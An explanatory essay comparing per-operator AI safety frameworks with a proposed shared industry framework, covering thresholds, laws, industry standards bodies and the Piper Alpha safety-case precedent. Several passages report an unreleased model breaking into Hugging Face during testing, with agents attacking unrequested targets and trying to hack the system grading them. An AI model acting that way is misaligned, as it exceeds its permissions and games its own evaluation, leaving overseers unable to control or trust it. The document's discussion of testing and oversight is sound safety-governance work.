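# Shared industry frameworks for assessing AI safety, and what software engineering consortia show about them

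## What an assessment framework is, and why each AI company has its own

In AI safety, an assessment framework is a document that sets out which risks of an AI system to examine, how to measure them, which results call for which safeguards, and who decides what happens next. Most leading AI companies have written one for their own systems. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. These are per-operator frameworks, meaning that the company that develops and runs the AI system (the operator) writes the framework, revises it and applies it to itself.

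The alternative is a shared framework that several operators would accept and all be assessed under. In the version considered here, an industry consortium would build the framework, with common terms and a shared pool of trained assessors. There is a precedent in software and systems engineering, where rival firms began building common assessment models in the 1980s.

### From a test result to a release decision

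Suppose an invented operator, Alder, has trained an invented model, Alder-3, and wants to sell access to it. (The figures are invented too.)

Alder's framework starts with a list of risk categories, including cyberattack. For cyberattack, it gives a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to the harm. In this one, a criminal of modest skill uses the model to break into company networks and extort money. The framework also sets a threshold, the level of capability at which Alder has promised to act. Here, the threshold is the ability to take over a reasonably well-defended company network with no human help. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so Alder uses a substitute test. It builds a simulated network, lets the model attack it 50 times, and treats the threshold as crossed if the model succeeds five times or more. Alder deliberately set that number low because tests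 tend to miss some of what a model can do.

Testers give Alder-3 hacking tools and use a version without the usual training to refuse such requests, since a thief or a clever user might get round the refusals. This is called capability elicitation. The model takes control of the network in 14 of 50 runs, which crosses the threshold, so Alder's framework now requires two safeguards. Alder must protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone would need to run a stolen copy. It must also add a filter to the public product to block requests for help with attacks. To pass, the filter must be beaten no more than 10 times in 1,000 tries by outside testers, but they beat it 60 times.

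Under Alder's decision rule, the safety officer reports the results and the chief executive decides, but may not approve a release while any safeguard is short of its pass mark. Alder therefore holds the model back, rebuilds the filter and repeats the test. This time seven tries succeed, so the filter passes and the chief executive approves the release. If Alder-3 had crossed a higher threshold, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in heavily protected systems, the rule would also have required Alder to halt further training until the safeguards were strong enough for that level.

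Every number in this example came from Alder, including the limit of five successes. If Alder had set the limit at 20, the same 14 successes would have triggered nothing, and Alder-3 would have gone on sale weeks earlier while fully complying with the framework.

Real frameworks follow the same logic. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe it as an "if-then" pairing. If a measurable indicator of risk reaches its threshold, a measurable indicator of the safeguards must reach its own threshold, and if it cannot, the company should pause. They also recommend that each company state its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Alder never stated one, so an outsider cannot tell whether its threshold of 10 failures in 1,000 is strict or lax.

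Real frameworks are mostly looser than Alder's. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to sort models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and says it does this for flexibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's experts draft a report arguing the case, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

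In 2026, OpenAI went through something close to the Alder story. Its framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model then in training, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had established by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

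### How the company frameworks arose

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the company's first version to 17 May 2024.

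Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. Each signatory promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The companies could choose their own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues judge that they did so in an ad hoc way, with little justification.

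There were reasons to leave the choice to the companies. Standards for managing AI risk were (and are) immature, so companies had little ready-made material to borrow. Much of the technical expertise was also inside the companies. The aviation and nuclear power industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas an AI framework has to cover capabilities that no model has yet.

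Four more companies signed after Seoul, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

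METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies. It lists nine elements and counts how many companies' policies contain each one.

| Element | Companies, of 12 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 | none |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
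| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every company includes some safeguards, some oversight and some way of revising the document, but fewer bind themselves to a test result. Elicitation is the least common element. Its absence matters because if a test fails to draw out what a model can do, the model will seem safely below a threshold when it is not.

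This kind of count includes an element even if it is weak. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria and gave none more than 34 percent. The count also hides differences in which risks the frameworks cover. Most deal with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many add AI that automates AI research, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. METR itself stresses that each policy is unique.

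### How a company's own document gains legal weight

These frameworks were voluntary until California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

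New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a framework (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also notes that a law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027. New York is still building the staff to enforce its act. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit in mid-November.

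The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The Code specifies the framework's content in more detail than the American laws do. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

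*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses its title phrase for California's approach, in which the state relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. In Alder's case, California could fine the company for releasing Alder-3 while 60 attempts in 1,000 beat the filter, but probably not for having set the pass mark at 100 in the first place. This gives companies some reason to promise less. The statute leaves room for common rules, since developers must also describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". How much that clause requires of them depends on whether the industry reaches a consensus.

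The document with legal weight may also not be a company's best-known one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The two documents divide up risks differently. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The contents list of the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

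### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's latest is version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the company announced in August that it would rework the framework. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI believes the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

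METR's inventory therefore describes some texts that have since changed. For Anthropic it used version 2.2, in which the company promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development where it has clear evidence of a significant lead over competitors. It is debatable whether that promise should be counted with an unconditional promise to halt, so the figure of 8 in 12 should be read with some care.

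### Who assesses, and what they look at

A consortium is a body that competing firms fund and govern jointly, in this case to develop methods or assessments. A standard is a published specification that many organisations agree to follow. A consortium, a government agency or an international standards organisation can write one. An assessor is any person or team that judges an operator or a system against a framework, including the operator's own staff. An auditor is an outside assessor who verifies the operator's claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

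A product test examines the AI system, such as whether Alder-3 can take over the network, while a process assessment examines how the organisation works, such as whether Alder ran that test before release, on a version without refusals, and whether the right person signed. An operator can do well on one and badly on the other. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and it specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that Anthropic followed those procedures, but not whether its models are safe. The engineering consortia mostly assessed processes, so their experience is more relevant to process assessments than to product tests.

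Supporters of shared frameworks and supporters of separate ones disagree on four questions, one of which is whether different companies' results can be compared. If a rival of Alder also reports 14 successes in 50, but on a network it built itself, the two results may not mean the same thing. Anterola and colleagues think companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. They propose harmonisation, meaning a common minimum threshold and a common way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. But a common measure helps only if different people apply it the same way, and it is an open question whether two trained teams given the same records from Alder would reach the same verdict.

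Another question is whether operators that earn good assessments go on to build safer systems or only get better at being assessed. The last question is who has the power to choose the five successes and the ten failures, change them as the technology changes, and stop a release. Under a per-operator framework, the operator has that power. In its own framework, Anthropic expects that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

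## The case for a shared industry framework

Under a shared framework, Alder could not choose its own limit of five successful attacks. Supporters argue for this in different ways, but at full strength the argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot compare results from separate frameworks, so they cannot tell which companies are careful.
2. A company with stricter rules pays for them in time and sales, while its rivals do not. Competition therefore pulls everyone's rules down, even at companies that would prefer to be careful.
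3. Assessors must learn each framework from scratch, and there are too few assessors for that.
4. What a company learns from a failed test or an accident mostly stays inside the company.

Supporters conclude that the companies should agree on one framework with a common minimum, and that one pool of trained assessors should apply it to all of them. The premise about competition matters most, because if caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, no company can fix the problem alone. The other three premises describe confusion and waste, which companies could reduce piecemeal.

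### Comparing one company's results with another's

Suppose a fictional rival company, Birch, reports that its model took over a test network in 3 of 50 runs, compared with 14 of 50 for Alder-3. Birch's model may be less dangerous, or Birch may have built a harder network, given the model worse hacking tools, or tested a version that still refuses such requests. A customer or regulator can't tell which from the two reports. If both companies ran the same test in the same way, readers could learn something about the models from the difference.

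Anterola and colleagues see the same problem in real thresholds. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks with international risk management standards and found both similarities and differences.

On its own, though, this argument supports only a common measurement, which is less than a shared framework. Alder and Birch could agree on a test network, publish comparable numbers, and still set different thresholds for acting, such as 5 successes and 20. To justify a common minimum as well, supporters need the premise about competition.

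### When a common minimum changes what companies do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the companies are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and that progress is outrunning anyone's understanding of the technology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a problem in game theory in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

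In this example with invented numbers, Alder and Birch each choose between strict and quick testing. Each company's profit is 10 before the following adjustments. Strict testing costs a company 2 in staff and delay. If only one company is strict, the quick one reaches customers first and takes 3 of the strict one's profit. Each quick release also costs both companies 3, because an accident with either company's model would damage trust in both. The table shows Alder's profit, and Birch's is the same with the roles reversed.

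| | Alder tests strictly | Alder tests quickly | Alder tests quickly, with a verified minimum in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch tests strictly | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Birch tests quickly | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without a common minimum, Alder earns 2 more by testing quickly, whatever Birch does (10 rather than 8 if Birch is strict, 4 rather than 2 if Birch is quick). The same is true for Birch. So both test quickly and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had been strict.

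Now suppose they adopt strict testing as a common minimum. Assessors have a 50% chance of catching a company that breaks this minimum, and a company they catch loses 6, perhaps because large customers buy only from companies that pass. The average loss is 3, which outweighs the gain of 2 from breaking it. Each company is now better off testing strictly whatever the other does, so both choose strict testing.

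The minimum changes Alder's choice only if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss is more than 2. If the assessors catch one offender in four, the average loss is 1.5, so Alder still tests quickly. If nothing happens to a company that fails, Alder faces the same choice as it did with no agreement. A shared document therefore adds very little to this part of the argument unless someone verifies compliance and failing has some consequence.

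Membership also matters, because if Birch stays outside the agreement and tests quickly, Alder earns 2 by keeping to the minimum and 4 by abandoning it.

Sometimes a common minimum is also unnecessary. If strict testing brought Alder an extra 3 from customers who value it, Alder would choose it without being required to. Amodei has long counted on a similar effect, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He still thinks this is a powerful force, but he now wants coordination and legislation as well.

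It is hard to know how closely real companies' incentives match those in the table. Some employees think the match is close. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted by Axios). Anthropic's decision to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry is also what we would expect if the premise were true. But OpenAI paused many Astra workloads in August without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. Competition therefore reduces caution but doesn't always eliminate it, and it is still unclear how much more cautious companies would be under a verified minimum.

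### Ten teams and twelve frameworks

The reduction in training time is easier to calculate. Suppose that ten teams of assessors (another invented number) must each be able to assess all twelve companies in METR's comparison. With separate frameworks, each team needs twelve courses, or 10 × 12 = 120 in total. With one shared framework, each team needs one course, or 10 in total. If a course lasts two weeks, sharing a framework reduces training from 240 team-weeks to 20.

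Revisions add to the difference. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was its fifth version of the year, so keeping ten teams current on that policy alone would have required up to 50 refresher courses by July.

This count is the most favourable to a shared framework, because real teams would specialise. If each team worked with only three companies, separate frameworks would need 30 courses. A shared framework would also probably be longer than any one company's, since it would have to cover the risks that each of the twelve companies cares about. If it took three times as long to learn, it would save no training time. Assessors would also still have to learn how each company trains and monitors its models.

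The premise is therefore strongest if a few assessors work for many companies. There are signs of this already. Amodei gives METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments.

### Lessons that stay inside one company

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to Amodei, a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

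Each company now decides for itself whether to revise its safety framework. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its own, but that framework applies only to OpenAI. With a shared framework, one revision would apply to every member. A common format for incident reports would also help people notice patterns. If five companies each have one minor incident of the same kind, someone who reads all five reports can see a trend where each company would see only an isolated case.

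The same case also counts against the premise, because OpenAI disclosed the incident and its rivals learned from it without any shared framework. Large, embarrassing failures tend to become known, so a common reporting rule would make more difference for near misses and failed tests, which a company has little reason to publish.

### The 2023 consortium proposal and the pooled fund

The idea of a joint body is about as old as the company frameworks. In October 2023, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, by Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, proposed an international consortium whose members would include AI developers and independent evaluators. They thought the new field of AI risk evaluation had too narrow a range of evaluators, divided its effort badly and suffered from perverse incentives. The consortium would help to manage responsible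 scaling policies and coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a danger. They recommended that the first steps be to collect feedback, do more research and hold workshops, then write a final proposal and seek funding.

One perverse incentive is easy to see. If Alder hires its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to keep Alder happy. A pooled assessment fund would weaken that reason. The operators would pay into a common pot, and whoever ran the pot would choose the assessor for each job and pay the bill. Alder would still bear part of the cost, but it could not replace an assessor that had given it a bad result. (Economists have tested a similar arrangement on pollution auditors.)

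A pooled fund would get more out of its assessors with a shared framework, because they would need to learn only one set of rules as they moved from company to company. The fund could still work without one, by paying for assessments against twelve different documents.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has and has not standardised

The AI industry already has a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, so it is the closest thing in AI to an engineering consortium.

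Its main contribution to assessment is a series of technical reports, published in 2025, on how to put company frameworks into practice. They cover risk categories and thresholds, capability tests, safeguards, and third-party assessment. In the same year, the members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum also helped set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023, with more than $10 million from the founding companies and philanthropists. That fund pays for independent safety research but does not assign assessors to companies, so it is not a pooled assessment fund in the sense above.

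The Forum has given its members a common outline and much of the same vocabulary through these reports. In METR's comparison, five of the Forum's six members had all nine elements in their policies, compared with one of the six companies outside it. This is consistent with the Forum having influenced its members, but it is weak evidence, because the Forum's founders included the companies that had thought about the subject longest.

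The reports let each company set the important numbers. The Forum has not given its members a common threshold, such as five successes in 50 on an agreed network, or a test that all of them must run. It does not license assessors, and it cannot stop a member from releasing a model. It helps companies that already want to be careful to do so well, but it does not change the gain from quick testing shown in the payoff table.

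Three of the Forum's four founders now want another body, probably because a forum for exchanging good practice is poorly placed to give one of its own members a failing assessment. Meta's membership may be another reason, since the three companies don't need Meta's agreement if they act on their own. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a new standards body.

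The government also alarmed the companies in June 2026, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A standing body with known tests would at least let a company predict what it had to pass.

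### Hassabis's standards body

In his essay of 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry runs and pays for it. It can discipline its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

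The body would first publish a set of benchmarks and a threshold score for each. Any model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it came from or whether its weights were public. Start-up and university models that fell short would be exempt.

If Alder-3 qualified, Alder would give the body access up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping on matters of national security. Alder would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, the model would have to pass them before Alder could release it in the US market. Alder would also work with the body on critical flaws found after release.

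Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body should later build "held-out" tests, kept secret so that no company could train a model to pass them. He also wants the body to encourage a supply of third-party auditors and, if the danger became serious enough, to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Most of the money would come from industry, because top researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. He told Axios that he wanted the board to have an independent majority and the body to be running, ideally, before the end of 2026.

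Other executives quickly endorsed the proposal, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

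### Amodei's plan

Amodei had earlier argued for a government agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would require testing and auditing of the most advanced models and could block or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main disagreement between the two men was that Amodei wanted the government to have the final say from the first day, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would start with voluntary testing.

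In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and had begun working with the evaluators by November. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked AI progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

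A company can take the first step with its own framework, but the second requires a shared one. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. But he does not want the companies to wait until everything is in place, and says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

The two plans change different parts of the payoff table. Evaluators inside a company raise the chance of catching it when it cuts corners. The later stage of Hassabis's plan raises the company's loss if it is caught, because a model that fails cannot be sold in the United States. A common minimum would need both a higher chance of detection and a larger loss.

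AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that, in response to the September essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would commit to one of the proposals and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". In November, Amodei proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models.

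### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay. Its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, added that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

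Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises these reports and the ones that followed. They give the Authority three functions:

- **Testing before release.** It would set standards for how companies test a model before they release it. For Alder and Birch, this could mean the same network, the same tools and the same number of runs.
- **Incident reporting.** It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, which could bring out some of the near misses that companies now keep to themselves.
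- **Qualifying auditors.** It would set standards for certifying outside auditors, so that a certificate earned once might be good for work at any member company.

These match three of the four premises closely. Whether they match the fourth, competition, depends largely on the Authority's enforcement powers, which the companies had not settled by late September. Setting standards for tests is also a smaller job than building and running them, as Hassabis wanted his body to do. The Authority's name was still provisional, and the working group was considering well-known people for chief executive.

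Even without powers of its own, the Authority could gain some legal force through the clause on "industry-consensus best practices" in California's SB 53. If the three companies' standards came to count as the consensus, every large developer under that law would have to describe how it uses them, including those that had never joined. That is a much weaker requirement than having to meet the standards.

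The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan's summary of The Information's report, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 29 September, the White House signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord may improve each company's internal practices, but it is not a common test or threshold.

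The loss of federal oversight matters most for the boldest part of Hassabis's plan, a coordinated slowdown. Rivals who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law, which is one reason Amodei thinks some coordination needs government support. An industry body acting alone could publish a testing method with less legal risk than it could arrange a slowdown.

The Authority could reportedly launch as early as December 2026. How much it could achieve depends partly on who joins, and some companies outside the group of three are hostile to it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them.

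## The case for each operator writing its own framework

Gomez's complaint is about who would write a shared framework, but defenders of separate frameworks think nobody should write one yet. They think Alder should keep setting its own limit of five successful attacks, because Alder knows Alder-3 better than any committee could and a limit set by a committee today would probably be wrong by next year.

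### What the operator knows, and what nobody knows yet

Alder's engineers know what data Alder-3 was trained on and which techniques improve its performance. If they have noticed that it loses track of long tasks unless it can keep notes, they will let it keep notes when they test it on the simulated network. A standard test for every company's models might not allow this, and Alder-3 would look weaker than it is.

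Companies also sell their models in different ways. Suppose Birch sells copies that banks run on their own computers. Birch can't see what the banks' staff ask the model, so it couldn't follow a rule that every company must monitor use, though the rule would make sense for Alder.

Another argument for separate frameworks is that the science is immature. A boiler standard can specify the thickness of the steel because engineers know how steel fails under pressure. Nobody yet knows how much real extortion corresponds to five successes in 50 on a simulated network. Stelling and colleagues looked in twelve company frameworks for numerical pass marks for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get round them may succeed, and found none. (Alder, the invented company, does set a limit, of 10 in 1,000.) A committee will struggle to choose a number for every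 company's models if companies won't commit to one for their own.

A number in a standard is also hard to change once laws and contracts refer to it, whereas OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework without needing anyone else's agreement.

But this is a better argument against a slow standard than against a shared one. Alder has to pick some number before it can release anything, and picking alone doesn't make it less ignorant. A joint body that revised its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggests, could keep up better than a company that revised its own once a year.

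### Parallel experiments and shared blind spots

If nobody knows the best method, it makes sense to try several. Companies have tried different schedules for testing their models. Naver's framework requires it to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft has promised to re-evaluate at least every six months, and Anthropic based its schedule on both elapsed time and the computing power used in training. If all the companies had adopted one schedule in 2024, they would have had no other schedule to compare it with.

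Separate frameworks may also protect against a shared mistake. Suppose Alder, Birch and a third invented company, Cedar, each have a model with the same dangerous ability. Suppose also that each test has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the other tests. The companies could all use one shared test, each write their own, or each run both the shared test and their own.

| | One shared test | Three separate tests | Shared test plus own test |
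|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies miss the ability | 20% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| At least one company misses it | 20% | 48.8% | 9.8% |

With separate tests, all three companies almost never miss the ability at once (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but the chance that at least one of them misses it more than doubles. The case for diversity therefore depends on companies telling each other what they find. If Alder finds the ability and warns the others, separate tests are far better than one shared test. They are worse if Alder keeps quiet and one dangerous release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

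The arrangement in the last column, in which companies keep their own methods on top of a common minimum, does best on both counts, although each company must run a second test. The blind-spot argument is therefore a strong objection to a shared framework that replaces all other methods, but a weak one to a framework that sets a minimum.

The assumption of independence also overstates the case for separate frameworks. AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their tests probably miss some of the same things.

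### The least willing member

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar negotiate a common limit on successful attacks. Alder wants 5, Birch wants 8 and Cedar wants 20. If all three must agree, Cedar can refuse anything below 20, so the limit will be 20. The agreement will change nothing at first, because Cedar already uses that limit and the other two already use stricter ones.

The industry standard might even do some harm. If all three companies can advertise that they meet it, Alder gets less credit for being stricter and may see less reason to remain so.

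The result depends on the voting rule, though. Under majority voting the companies would settle on 8, because Alder and Birch both prefer 8 to 20, while Birch and Cedar both prefer 8 to 5. Cedar would then have to tighten its limit or leave. Even a lax minimum has some value if it stops companies from weakening their limits further. The argument is strongest against a voluntary body that needs every member's consent, and such bodies are the easiest to set up.

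### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

The best precedent for separate frameworks comes from the North Sea. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a disaster on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people and destroyed Piper Alpha, a major oil production platform. The government set up a public inquiry under a judge, Lord Cullen, who reported in 1990.

Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid rules on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Cullen thought many of these rules were too restrictive because they imposed solutions rather than objectives, and he found that they had fallen behind the technology (report summarised in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

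A rule might require every platform to have a certain type of fire wall between the drilling area and the living quarters. The wall could save lives on one platform but do nothing about the main danger on another, where a different layout lets smoke come up from below. The second operator would still have obeyed the rule. Offshore Engineer, a trade magazine, describes the danger as an operator meeting the letter of the regulations and then stopping.

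Cullen recommended that each operator instead write a safety case for each of its installations. This is a document in which the operator argues, with evidence, that it has the dangers under control. It has to do the following:

- identify the major hazards on that particular installation, and show how the operator will control the risks to the people there;
- show that workers have a temporary refuge from fire and a way to escape;
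- show that the company's management system is adequate, which means setting out its objectives, how it will reach them, what standard of performance it must meet and how it will monitor that standard.

The government made the regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993. Baily (1996) reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995.

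The safety case resembles a company framework, except that a regulator reads it and must accept it. In Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister tells the Commons that Cullen recommended that no new installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case. An operator also needs fresh acceptance before it makes a material change to the case, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. The current law, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, requires the operator to show that it has adequate arrangements for audit. It also requires verification, in which independent and competent people check the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident.

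HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, describes accepting a safety case as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". Acceptance means that the operator has supplied the required information and made a reasoned case. If there is evidence that the operator is breaking safety law in a way that could lead to a major accident, the case must include a plan to correct the breach.

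If this regime covered AI, Alder would still choose its own limit of five successes. But it would have to explain to a regulator why it chose five rather than two, and it could not release Alder-3 until the regulator accepted the explanation. To raise the limit to 20 later, it would have to go back to the regulator. The precedent therefore supports letting operators write their own frameworks, but it does not support letting them approve those frameworks themselves.

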